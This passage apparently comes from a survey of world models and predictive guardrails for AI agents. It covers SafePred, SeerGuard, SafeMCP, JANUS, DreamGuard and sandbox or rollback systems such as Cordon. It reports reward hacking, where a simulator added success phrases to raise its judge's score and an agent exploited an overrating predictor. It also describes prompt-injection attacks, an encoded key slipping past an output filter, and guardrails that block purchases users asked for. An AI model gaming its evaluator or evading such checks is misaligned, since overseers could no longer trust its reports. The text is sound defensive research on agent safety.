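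In one example, an agent requests data from a web server on its own machine and passes the result to a program that formats it. The model reasons that Node.js is missing, so the server never started and the request will fail. Because the agent has silenced error messages for the request, the formatting program will receive empty input and report a specific error. A reactive guardrail given only the command would have little basis for predicting this.

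During reinforcement learning, the model also learned to raise the judge's score by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. The Qwen Team countered this with the program's checks and by telling the judge which parts of a response had to match exactly. A simulator that added such phrases would be a particularly bad guardrail, because it would report success regardless of what the action did.

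To compare models, the team built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 predictions with the real response for each. The actions come from five strong models working on nine established benchmarks. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the real response and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness from 1 to 5. The score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to 0–100, so a score of 58 does not mean that 58% of predictions were correct. Two other judge models gave different scores but ranked the simulators almost identically.

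| Model | Tool calls | Search | Command line | Software engineering | Screens (three domains) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| Same base model without this training | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 57.8 |
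| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 56.6 |

Qwen-AgentWorld has the highest overall score, but it leads GPT-5.4 by less than half a point and ranks fifth on the screen domains. It also has an advantage because its reinforcement learning rewarded it on the same five criteria that the benchmark uses. Its four-point gain over its base model is clearer evidence that the training helped, though part of that gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly. All models did worst on search, where the right answer depends on web pages that change constantly.

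The judge requires an exact match for results that follow from the action and the history, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written. For things that were already on the machine, such as installed software versions, the prediction only has to be plausible. This is reasonable because the simulator has no way to determine them, but it means the judge doesn't penalize the errors that matter in the Python example. Whether the package manager depends on the old Python version is a fact about the existing machine, so a simulator could predict the output of a plausible machine without that dependency and still score well.

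The Qwen Team also measured predictions that an agent makes in its own reasoning. They trained a smaller model with only the reinforcement learning stage, had it work on command-line tasks, and checked each turn in which it wrote down what it expected to happen. Its predictions were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before training. The agent chose when to predict, so these figures may not apply to turns in which it made no prediction.

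A simulator can train useful agents without being faithful, so success in training an agent is weak evidence of fidelity. For search, the Qwen Team had the simulator invent fictional worlds and withhold full answers from its search results, which forced the agent to open pages. An agent trained in these worlds scored 50.3 on a benchmark of real web searches, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine. Yet search was the domain where the simulator's predictions were least accurate.

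### Predicting a program line by line

Predictions of a program's behaviour are easier to score than predictions of a website's, because running the same code on the same input usually gives the same result. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) presents Code World Model, an open 32-billion-parameter model that predicts what Python code does as it runs. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) calls it the first openly available language model trained at large scale on records of code execution.

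The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables (values that exist only inside a function) before and after each line. These records are called traces. Given the code and a starting point, the model predicts the next line to run and the variables afterwards, then continues from there. This sequence of predictions is a rollout in which each line of code is an action.

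The final model gets 94.3% right on CruxEval Output, a test that asks what a short Python function will return. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports 85.0% on 800 problems from the same test for models that write out the function's execution trace, which means about one prediction in seven is wrong.

The function traces disregard global variables, which exist outside any one function, and external side effects. External side effects include writing a file, sending a message or changing a database. Suppose an agent wants to run a function that deletes old files and returns their number:

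| Line of code | What the trace records | What changes outside the program |
|---|---|---|
| Make a list of old files | The list contains two file names | Nothing |
| Delete every file on the list | The list is unchanged | Two files disappear |
| Return the length of the list | The function returns 2 | Nothing |

A model could predict this trace perfectly without predicting that any file will disappear. A tool that helps people write and debug code can reasonably leave out such effects, but a safety check needs to include them.

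Code World Model's other training data included some outside effects. The Meta team recorded 3 million trajectories of agents editing files and running shell commands in containers, and trained the model to predict the output. The model can learn from this that a deleted file no longer appears in a folder listing, but it learns about such an effect only when a later command displays it.

### Real runs that correct the predictions

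Real runs are sometimes possible but too expensive to use for every candidate. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that proposes changes to the training of small language models. Testing whether a change helps requires training a model with it. In the paper's example, one run takes 45 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning requires evaluating 25,600 proposals, which would cost more than $16 million.

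LM2LM has a language model, GPT-6 Sol, predict how much each proposal will help. The model's prompt contains the results of 100 real runs. The agent learns from these predictions. At three points in its training, the researchers carry out some of the proposals that the model rates highest and add the measured results to the prompt. In total, LM2LM uses 200 real runs.

Without the corrections, the model's predictions became less accurate than guessing. The researchers measured how often the model correctly predicted which of two proposals would help more, where guessing scores 0.5. The uncorrected model scored 0.72 early in training. By step 128, the agent had learned to make proposals that the model overrated, and the score had fallen to 0.37. With a fourth round of corrections, and 236 real runs in total, the score was still 0.61.

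For example, the uncorrected model predicted that one change to an optimizer would produce a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on a normalised scale, but the real result was a drop of 1.46. The agent then concentrated on the family of models for which it could propose such changes, raising that family's share of its proposals from 30% to 79%. In the corrected version, the first round of real runs included this change, and the family's share fell to 8%.

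The researchers' choice of runs also affected the gain, measured here as the reduction in a model's prediction error on new text, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Source of the 100 extra real runs | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Proposals the model rated highest | 17.1 |
| Random records unrelated to the agent's current proposals | 14.8 |
| Random choice from the agent's current proposals | 10.8 |

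The optimizer's curse is strongest among the highest-rated proposals, so testing them finds the overestimates that the agent is about to learn from. A developer would still want to test a proposal in a real run before adopting it, because about 39% of the final agent's proposals for this type of model made the model worse.

A guardrail could combine the two methods in a similar way. An operator could use an isolated copy to run both the flagged actions and a sample of those the world model rated safe, then give the model the results. This would reveal some of the harms the model had missed. Lin and colleagues did not test this. It would be harder than their case because each of their runs ends with a number that measures success, while a harm in a copy may go unnoticed.

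### What average accuracy leaves out

*LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests do not show whether a world model supports good decisions. If two actions are really worth 80 and 100, predictions of 80 and 200 still lead to the better action, while predictions of 80 and 70 lead to the worse one despite being closer to the true values. The paper also points out that some states matter much more than others. Someone walking along a cliff needs accurate predictions about the ground near the edge more than about a field that the path never crosses. And when an agent fails, you cannot tell from its task score whether the world model, the search or the choice of candidate actions caused the failure.

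One proposal is to test separately whether a model can tell that a plan will work, whether it can suggest useful actions, and whether it can find a plan using both abilities. In 31 text environments, the success of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended more on a few key steps than on the length of the task. Both models are now old, and all the plans they had to verify were correct, so a model that approved everything would have passed the verification test. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude from a survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, that researchers have well-established methods for checking an artificial environment's correctness but have studied its fidelity much less.

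The key steps in these tests are the ones that decide whether a task succeeds. The same argument applies with more force to harmful steps, which are rarer. Suppose 10 of 10,000 steps cause harm:

| | Ordinary steps predicted correctly | Harmful steps predicted correctly | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 0 of 10 | 98.9% |
| Model B | 98% | 10 of 10 | 98.0% |

Model A has the higher average but is useless as a guardrail. Even a perfect average would not show that a model works as a guardrail if the test measures only how well it predicts what appears on the screen. The Linux command that deletes a folder normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so a model that predicts no output is exactly right whether the folder held temporary files or the only copy of someone's thesis.

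A model may also predict the results of harmful steps less accurately than those of ordinary ones. In the text games and the online shop, Li and colleagues found that plans made in the simulator often transferred less well to the real environment when a weaker agent behaved differently from the one in the training data. Harmful actions may be similarly unfamiliar to a model if they are rare in its training data. The Qwen Team removed screen recordings in which the environment had failed, for example with a missing file or a server error. This gives the model cleaner data about what actions do, but fewer examples of failures.

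Like the web benchmarks, a random sample of steps contains too few harmful ones to measure risk recall, the share of harmful steps that a model catches. Even if a model caught 90 of 100 harmful steps, its true recall could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. Experimenters can write that many harmful cases themselves, but harms that someone thought of in advance may be easier to predict than harms that nobody foresaw.

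## Experiments that use predictions to block unsafe actions

In 2026, several teams built and tested predictive guardrails. These guardrails only have to predict whether an action's effects would break a rule or lead towards harm, not everything the action would change. In most of the published tests, guarded agents caused less harm than unguarded ones, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the predictions.

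### How SafePred turns policies into a risk score

SafePred, the guardrail from the Python example, starts with ordinary safety documents. A language model extracts their rules, merges any that overlap, and writes each one as a record with an identifier, a scope, a description and a risk level. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must help with the user's task.

The world model receives the screen description, the proposed action, up to seven recent steps, the rules, the task and the agent's current plan. It forecasts how the action would change the screen and affect the task in the long term, such as by creating an obstacle that nobody can undo. It then lists the rules the action would break. If there are any, it explains what would go wrong and suggests an alternative.

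A fixed formula converts the list of broken rules into a risk score, and the action may run if the score does not exceed a threshold. In one example, a user asks an agent to indent some lines of code, but a message planted on the screen orders it to stop working. When the agent is about to obey the message, the world model finds two broken rules and gives a score of 0.8. It predicts "No observable changes" to the screen, so the verdict is based on the agent's current action, and a reactive guardrail could have reached the same verdict.

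The forecast matters more in another case, where an agent running a script as administrator is about to enter the placeholder "password" at the password prompt. The world model predicts that a password written into a command could later turn up in logs or shared code. The agent then waits for the user to type the password.

If every candidate action scores above the threshold, none runs. The agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes new actions, which go through the same check. The published algorithm limits the number of attempts but doesn't define what happens after the last one. Anyone who deploys it has to decide whether the agent should then stop, ask a person or take the least risky action.

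Chen and colleagues avoid multi-step rollouts because something may interfere midway and because world models usually learn to predict only the next state, so errors build up over a chain of predictions. A direct long-term forecast cannot account for a later attack either, but it depends less on predicting each intermediate screen correctly. They do not compare the two methods experimentally.

### SafePred's results

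Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent that used GPT-4o. They used 100 of the tasks in OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, and 84 tasks from WASP, which tests web agents against prompt injection, meaning text in a page or file that is disguised as an instruction to the agent.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: rules followed | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: rules followed | WASP: task completed |
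|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The paper's claim of over 97.6% safety refers to the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules. The claimed improvement of up to 21.4% is the percentage-point difference between SafePred and HarmonyGuard in WASP tasks completed. HarmonyGuard checks an agent's output against written rules and returns corrections. Both guardrails used the language model Qwen3-Max. SafePred's advantage in safety is smaller than its advantage in task completion. Its agent followed the rules in four more WASP tasks and six more OS-Harm tasks than HarmonyGuard's.

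Another test suggests that SafePred is only slightly better at recognising unsafe actions. It labelled 90.6% of recorded steps from WASP correctly, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard and 89.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a reactive model. The reactive model also raised fewer false alarms than SafePred (2.5% against 4.5%). Much of the gain in completed tasks therefore probably comes from the advice and the revised plans. SafePred also flags actions that repeat earlier ones, which helps an agent get out of a loop even when no harm is likely.

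All the WASP attacks take effect immediately, so they provide little evidence about long-term prediction. To test it, Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks (22 tasks and a variant of each) in which an agent might, for example, leave insecure code behind. The unguarded agent and HarmonyGuard's agent each followed the rules in 41 tasks, while SafePred's agent followed them in all 44. An agent with only a general safety prompt also followed the rules in all 44, but it completed just one task.

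The paper gives SafePred a completion rate of 35% on these 44 tasks, but that is its rate on all 100. SafePred completed 24 of the other 56 tasks, so it completed 11 of the 44, or 25%. The unguarded agent completed 10. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecast, the agent followed the rules in 41 tasks and completed 10. The direct evidence for long-term prediction is therefore three more tasks without a violation and one more completed.

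SafePred raised the average number of tokens per task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled the time, to about the same as with HarmonyGuard. To reduce this overhead, Chen and colleagues trained a smaller world model, SafePred-8B, to imitate the predictions of three larger models. They generated all 1,575 training examples from OS-Harm and then tested the model on OS-Harm, so the result does not show how well it handles unfamiliar tasks. Even on OS-Harm, the agent using SafePred-8B followed the rules in 94% of tasks, one percentage point lower than with the general safety prompt, and completed 23%, one point higher than the unguarded agent.

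### Checking a tap on a phone

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate a phone. The guardrail first screens the user's instruction and refuses requests such as "Factory reset my phone". It lets "Share the first image in the album" through because the risk depends on what the image shows. Before each tap, it uses the screenshot and the proposed action to predict the next screen in words. It then labels the action safe or unsafe, with a short reason but no graded risk score. An unsafe label ends the task, whereas SafePred lets the agent try something else.

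The team trained the model on 148,000 examples, including general safety questions, phone screens with safety labels, invented descriptions of risky phone use and 48,000 yes-or-no questions about what a screen will show next. In one invented example, a user asks an agent to buy a white T-shirt, and the tap on the checkout button is labelled unsafe because it leads to an unauthorised payment. A model trained on such examples may refuse purchases its user has asked for.

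The main test used MobileSafetyBench, with 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Yu and colleagues combine the outcomes into two scores:

risk-cost = α × (high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) × (low-risk tasks refused)

safety-utility = ω × (high-risk tasks refused) + (1 − ω) × (low-risk tasks completed)

With α = 0.8, SeerGuard lowered the risk-cost score from 0.301 to 0.145 for GPT-5.1, from 0.368 to 0.180 for Gemini-3.1, and from 0.347 to 0.135 for Qwen3-VL. With ω = 0.8, it raised the safety-utility score for all three models, with the largest increase for Qwen3-VL, from 0.191 to 0.596. With equal weights, however, GPT-5.1's safety-utility score fell from 0.703 to 0.668.

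Because the paper gives each score at several weights, one can solve for the underlying rates. For unguarded GPT-5.1, the risk-cost score is 0.301 at α = 0.8 and 0.192 at α = 0.5. Both are correct only if the agent completed about 37% of the high-risk tasks and refused 1% of the low-risk ones. The same method gives the other rates:

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard |
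|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% |

GPT-5.1 with SeerGuard failed at 27 of the 100 low-risk tasks that it would otherwise have completed. Yu and colleagues describe the loss of usability as minimal, but many users would not accept this many failures.

The check before each tap prevented more high-risk tasks than the instruction screening did. Qwen3-VL completed 13% of the high-risk tasks with only the action check, compared with 38% with only the screening. The safety training mainly reduced false alarms. When the team used Qwen3-VL without the safety training as the guard, the agent completed 14% of the high-risk tasks, nearly as few as with the trained guard, but it refused 29% of the low-risk tasks, compared with 17% with the trained guard.

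In another test, the model labelled 102 unsafe and 102 safe recordings of phone use. It flagged 79% of the unsafe ones, but the published precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. If only 1 in 100 recordings were unsafe, about 2% of those it flagged would be unsafe. The model also saw each complete recording, so this test measures how well it recognises harm rather than predicts it.

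Yu and colleagues tested prediction separately with yes-or-no questions about the next screen. Their model answered 76.2% correctly, compared with 83.2% for people and 70.2% for the untrained Qwen3-VL. MobileWorld, a version of Qwen3-VL that other researchers had trained only to predict screens, answered 71.4% correctly but was worse than the untrained model at labelling the recordings. Predicting screens better therefore did not by itself improve how well the model recognised risk.

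### Removing tools, forecasting the whole run and tracking risk

SafePred and SeerGuard act only after the agent proposes an action. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also limits which tools the agent can call next. Its guardrail runs on the server that gives the agent its tools. When the agent calls a tool, a model predicts the resulting state and identifies the tools that would be dangerous there. The server removes those tools from the agent's next list, and blocks the current call if the predicted state is unsafe.

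In the paper's example, an agent gains access to an administrator account, then disables a firewall to keep its connection. If the server removes the tool for disabling the firewall, the agent opens only the port it needs. This method resembles the shields described earlier, but it uses a learned prediction instead of an exhaustive model, so it does not guarantee safety.

On ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools, SafeMCP raised a GPT-4o agent's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its utility score from 0.25 to 0.22. But Wang and colleagues built their training data with the tools of ToolEmu and AgentHarm, two of their three test sets, and wrote the third themselves. They say transfer to unfamiliar domains remains a problem.

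They also measured what each training stage contributed on AgentHarm, where a lower score on harmful requests is better. The full model scored 0.19. The score rose to 0.26 without the stage in which the model learns what tools do, and to 0.36 without the final reinforcement learning on safety labels and tool lists. Learning to predict therefore helped, but less than practice in making the safety decision.

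*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes VANGUARD, a model trained to forecast the rest of a task. In the paper's example, an agent is going to update a graphics driver so it can train a model, but an earlier project on the same machine needs the old driver. VANGUARD reads the history so far, writes a summary of what is likely to follow, and uses that summary to judge whether the agent should continue. Its 75,180 training examples came from simulated tasks in which one language model played the agent and another produced the tools' responses.

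During training, each forecast earned a reward for its accuracy and its usefulness:

reward = (1 − λ) × (similarity to the actual continuation) + λ × (average reward of the verdicts based on the forecast)

With λ = 0.5, a forecast with a similarity of 0.8 that leads to verdicts worth 0.5 earns 0.65, while one with a similarity of only 0.6 that leads to verdicts worth 0.9 earns 0.75. The model therefore learns to mention the details that matter for safety, even if it describes the rest of the task less accurately.

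Xiong and colleagues then changed or removed the forecast. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded across three benchmarks and the share of harmless tasks completed on one of them.

| Version | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full VANGUARD | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| No forecast when judging | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| No training in forecasting | 14.9% | 52.6% |
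| Forecasts rewarded only for accuracy | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| True continuation instead of a forecast | 5.2% | 68.0% |

This is the best evidence among the five systems that forecasts improve a guardrail's decisions, but it is not conclusive. A model that has learned to judge with a forecast may do badly without one simply because the input is unfamiliar, and the version without forecasting practice also had less varied training. With forecasts rewarded only for accuracy, the guardrail stopped about as many attacks as it did with no forecasting, and it caused more harmless tasks to fail. Even when given the true continuation instead of a forecast, the model let 5.2% of attacks succeed, so most of its remaining failures come from its judgement rather than its forecasts.

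The guardrail was also much weaker early in a task. When it was given only the first quarter of each run, 28% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.5% when it was given half. Evidence of a delayed harm often appears only after the agent has taken many of the steps that lead to it.

*DreamGuard* uses a small recurrent network instead of a language model's written forecasts. The network keeps a summary of the run as a fixed-size list of numbers, updates it for each proposed action, and predicts the next summary. From this it calculates the risk that the action is immediately harmful and the risk that the run is heading towards harm. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link. Each step looks routine, but the predicted risk that the run is heading towards harm should rise before the link exists.

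To teach the network this, its developers gave the steps before a harmful action a label that shrinks with distance. The last step before the harm gets 1, the step before that e^(−1/ρ), and so on. With ρ = 2, the labels would be 1, 0.61 and 0.37. While the agent runs, the guardrail combines the immediate risk p₁ with two running averages of the longer-term risk, p₂ and p₃. If all three have equal weight, the formula is

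S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 give a combined score of 0.61, so several low risks can together stop a run. The developers set the thresholds on runs known to be safe, to limit false alarms. A high immediate risk blocks the action, while a high combined score puts it on hold.

DreamGuard takes 25 milliseconds per call on average, against about 1.7 seconds per step for SeerGuard. DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. A guardrail that stopped every run at the first step would score 100% on that measure, so the online test is more informative. In that test, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.92% and kept 90.38% of task utility. The drawback of its faster method is that its predictions are lists of numbers, which a reviewer cannot read to see what outcome it predicted.

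| | SafePred | SeerGuard | SafeMCP | JANUS | DreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Screen change, effect on the task, broken rules | Next screen, in words | State after a tool call, dangerous tools | Summary of what follows | Numerical summary of the next state, two kinds of risk |
| How far ahead | Next step, plus later effects in one jump | One step | One step, plus the tools available there | Rest of the run | One step, with risk labels that reach further |
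| How the predictor learns | A prompted large model, or a small one that imitates it | Fine-tuning on 148,000 examples | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on simulated runs | Training on recorded runs, then on risk labels |
| Who decides | A threshold, and the agent revises | The same model, which ends the task | The same model, which removes tools or blocks the call | The same model, in a separate judgement | Thresholds set on safe runs |
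| Cost | 1.9 times the tokens, 3 times the time | About 1.7 seconds per step | One run of an 8-billion-parameter model per tool call | A forecast and a judgement at each step | 25 milliseconds per call |
| Main result | Rules followed on WASP: 54.8% → 97.6% | High-risk tasks completed by GPT-5.1: 37% → 13% | Safety score on ToolEmu with GPT-4o: 0.42 → 0.99 | Average attack success on four benchmarks: 39.7% → 7.1% | 72.9% safety and 90.4% utility in the online test |

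The results in the last row come from different tasks and different definitions of safety, so they do not rank the systems.

### Small tests and shared judges

Several of the benchmarks are too small to detect rare failures. SafePred's agent broke no rules in 44 long-term tasks, but an agent that broke them in 6.6% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of the same result. The tests of JANUS are larger, with 949 attacks from one benchmark and 2,000 tasks from another. Dangerous situations are also far more common in all of these benchmarks than in ordinary work, so the results are poor evidence of how often a guardrail would interrupt an agent in normal use.

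Language models often judge whether a guardrail succeeded. On OS-Harm, a language model judged both whether SafePred's agent completed the task and whether it followed the rules. On WASP, fixed rules checked completion instead. GPT-5.5 labelled the training examples for JANUS. If a guardrail and a judge learned from similar text, both can miss the same harm, and the harmful run is then counted as safe.

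SafePred's scores also benefited from its safety policies, which Chen and colleagues took from the papers that introduced OS-Harm and WASP. The policies therefore roughly matched what the benchmarks count as violations. A company deploying SafePred would have to write policies for harms it has not seen yet. HarmonyGuard and the agent with rules in its prompt also received structured policies, so this overlap affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between the methods.

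Delayed harm is the main argument for predictive guardrails, but tests rarely run long enough to observe it. For example, if an agent changes the system's Python version, a judge reading the task record may call the change unwise, but nobody restarts the machine a week later to see what fails. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks focus on immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harms.

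### Comparisons that leave the cause open

The choice of baselines can make a guardrail look better than it is. Xiong and colleagues report that VANGUARD improves protection by 15.9 percentage points over the average of six other defences. The best of the six, an ordinary Qwen3-8B model that checked each step, let 16.0% of attacks succeed on average, 8.9 points more than VANGUARD. Several of the other baselines, such as Llama Guard, were designed to moderate chatbots rather than to judge the effects of a tool call. For whole tasks, Yu and colleagues compared SeerGuard only with unguarded agents, a prompting method and versions of SeerGuard itself.

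SafePred's agent used GPT-4o, and SafeMCP's agents used models of the same generation, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer model may avoid some of the mistakes that these guardrails caught, so the same number of interruptions would prevent fewer mistakes.

None of the main comparisons separates the effect of a prediction from the effect of interrupting the agent. A guardrail that ends tasks would prevent some harm even if it chose them at random. SeerGuard reduced the share of low-risk tasks that GPT-5.1 completed from 92% to 65%. Random stopping with the same proportional loss would have reduced high-risk completions from 37% to about 26%. SeerGuard reduced them to 13%, which is clearly better than chance, but random stopping would account for nearly half of that reduction.

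If a guardrail randomly asks the agent for a new action, the request alone should not help much, because the next proposal is about as likely to be unsafe as the last. But a message that mentions a safety rule may make the agent more careful, regardless of the forecast it contains. The reactive guardrail in *OSGuard* uses the same retry cycle without a forecast.

HarmonyGuard is the closest to a control in the SafePred experiments, because it also returns corrections and uses the same language model. But SafePred also revises the agent's plan, so prediction is not the only difference between them. Chen and colleagues removed the short-term and long-term forecasts one at a time, but not together. To better isolate the effect of prediction, a test could keep SafePred's rules, interruptions and planning advice, and replace only the forecast with wrong or irrelevant text of similar length. Zhao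 and colleagues ran this kind of test on similar guardrails and found that safety gains can persist even when the forecasts are corrupted.

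## Experiments that run actions in a copy or hold their effects back

An agent that runs a command in a copy of the machine can see what the command does to the files there instead of predicting it. The agent can also act on the real machine if the system can hold back or undo the effects. Between 2024 and 2026, several teams built agent systems that work this way, using methods mostly from databases and operating systems. These systems can restore a computer's files quickly and often completely, but someone or something still has to judge whether to keep the changes.

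### Making an isolated copy

A container is a group of programs that share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, but can access only their own files, processes and network. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which isolates it more strongly from the host. Either one isolates the agent's work, but to be a copy of the real machine, it must also start with that machine's contents.

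Copy-on-write avoids duplicating every file. An overlay implements it by placing an empty, writable layer on top of the existing files, which become read-only. All changes go into the top layer, so the system can roll back by discarding that layer.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses overlays to save an agent's state after each step. It freezes the current top layer and adds an empty one above it, so saving copies no files. Standard Linux overlays fix their layers at the start, so the team had to modify them to add layers while the agent has files open.

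Restoring the files alone can leave the machine in a state that never existed. If an agent's Python session has loaded new settings from a file and the system then restores only the file, the session keeps using settings that are no longer on disk. DeltaBox therefore saves files and memory together. It keeps a frozen copy of the running process and starts a new process from it when the agent goes back. Dong and colleagues compare this with other methods:

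| Method | What it restores | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Git working folder | Files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Duplicate of the whole folder | Files | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Saved Docker container, then a restart | Files | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| File-system or disk snapshot | Files | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| Virtual machine snapshot (Firecracker) | Memory | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
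| DeltaBox | Files and memory | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox can be this fast because a single step changes little. In the team's coding tasks, a step changed on average 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the file data. The speed matters most for an agent that often backtracks. A simpler method, which copies the files back and repeats all earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds per restore. 100 restores would take about 24 minutes with that method and 0.2 seconds with DeltaBox.

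### What a copy leaves out

An operator can clone a user's files but not the bank's servers, the colleague who will read a message, or another customer who is about to book the same seat. If the copy can reach the network, the agent can still transfer real money or send messages that people read, and discarding the copy does not undo these effects.

Blocking the network avoids these effects, but commands that need the network then fail. The operator can instead give the agent a stand-in reply, but this reintroduces prediction, because someone has to guess how the real service would respond. If the stand-in reply confirms a payment that the bank would have refused, the agent's later steps are based on a false result.

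The copy also goes out of date. If an agent works in it for 20 minutes while another agent edits the same file, making the first agent's version permanent would erase the other's work. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording what each task has read. If an earlier task then changes that information, Atomix cancels the later task before its changes become final. It can detect only changes that go through it, so it could miss an edit the owner makes in an ordinary text editor.

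### Cordon's check of a whole task

Chen and colleagues' Cordon treats each task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. It keeps file changes in a shadow layer and outgoing messages in an outbox until a validator has checked them. It also records each new result's lineage, the paper's term for the earlier results on which it depends.

In the paper's example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads application logs that contain an API key, which is a password that programs use. It then summarises the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message to the on-call team on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step looks reasonable on its own. Cordon records the connection between them:

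log → summary → Slack message

The log contains a secret, so Cordon treats the summary and the message as derived from a secret. The message stays in the outbox. At the end of the task, the validator checks for any path from a secret to a destination that lacks permission to receive it. If it finds one, Cordon discards the file changes and cancels the message.

A filter that reads only the outgoing message would probably catch the unencoded key but could miss an encoded version. Chen and colleagues give a general reason why such filters fail. Suppose two tasks end with the same message, containing a 20-character string that is a build number in one task and the encoded key in the other. The filter receives the same input both times, so it must give the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of the tasks. Cordon can tell the tasks apart because the string's lineage differs.

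The same rule can also stop harmless messages. For example, it can stop a summary that the on-call team needs, even if the summary leaves out the key, because the summary still depends on the log. Cordon can then ask a person to approve one message to one destination within a limited time. The person has to decide whether the summary reveals anything sensitive, since the lineage alone does not show this.

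### Cordon's results

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, built by combining nine categories of existing defences with five kinds of harm: writing to a sensitive file, writing to one through a command, sending out a secret, using a command to send out something derived from a secret, and deleting many files. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45 workflows, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. Adapters that the team wrote to imitate existing defences, such as prompt filters and sandbox rules, stopped 14 of the harmful effects in time, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

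Running a command can reveal effects that reading it would miss. In one workflow, the agent follows a setup note and runs a routine-looking helper command, which adds data to the machine's configuration for SSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. This change could affect who can log in. The agent's request doesn't mention SSH, but when the command runs on the shadow layer, the write appears in the list of changes and Cordon blocks it.

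The score of 45 out of 45 is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon's rules cover, and they also wrote the adapters. The 14 successes are a total for nine categories of defence, each tested separately on only five workflows, so they do not show what several defences would stop together. Every workflow was harmful, so a system that rejected everything would also have scored 45.

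Cordon did not obstruct ordinary work when the team tested it on parts of two standard benchmarks. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a set of 40 tasks, this would be a difference of one task. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the agent completed every task with and without Cordon. A harder test would use harmless tasks in which the agent reads a secret and then has to send a message, because lineage is most likely to cause false alarms there.

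To test rollback, the team had an agent take a bad step, undid it, and checked whether the agent could carry on. They ran five such cases three times each.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median file differences left | Agent could carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.2 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11.0 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.7 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Restoring with Git leaves behind new untracked files. Cleaning removes those files, but it failed in the case where the agent had changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is fast partly because Cordon does more work beforehand. The whole sequence of bad step, rollback and check took a median of 179 ms with Cordon and 111 ms with Git reset and clean.

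On the risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds with Cordon when the approver accepted every request. When the approver refused, the average fell to 23.6 seconds, mainly because refusals ended tasks early. The prototype also copies the project folder before running a command, which takes longer for larger projects.

### Undoing actions afterwards

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people can often judge an action more easily by its result than by reading the code beforehand. They add that checking the process may be better for an audit report. Their system lets the agent act, gives the user a way to undo the action, and limits the damage where undoing is impossible.

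For a database, GoEX offers two ways to undo an action. It can keep the database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the change, which is reliable but can make other users wait. Or it can have a language model write a reverse operation, such as deleting a record that the agent added. To test the reverse operation, the model also writes a small imitation of the database. GoEX runs the action and its reversal on the imitation in a container and checks the outcome.

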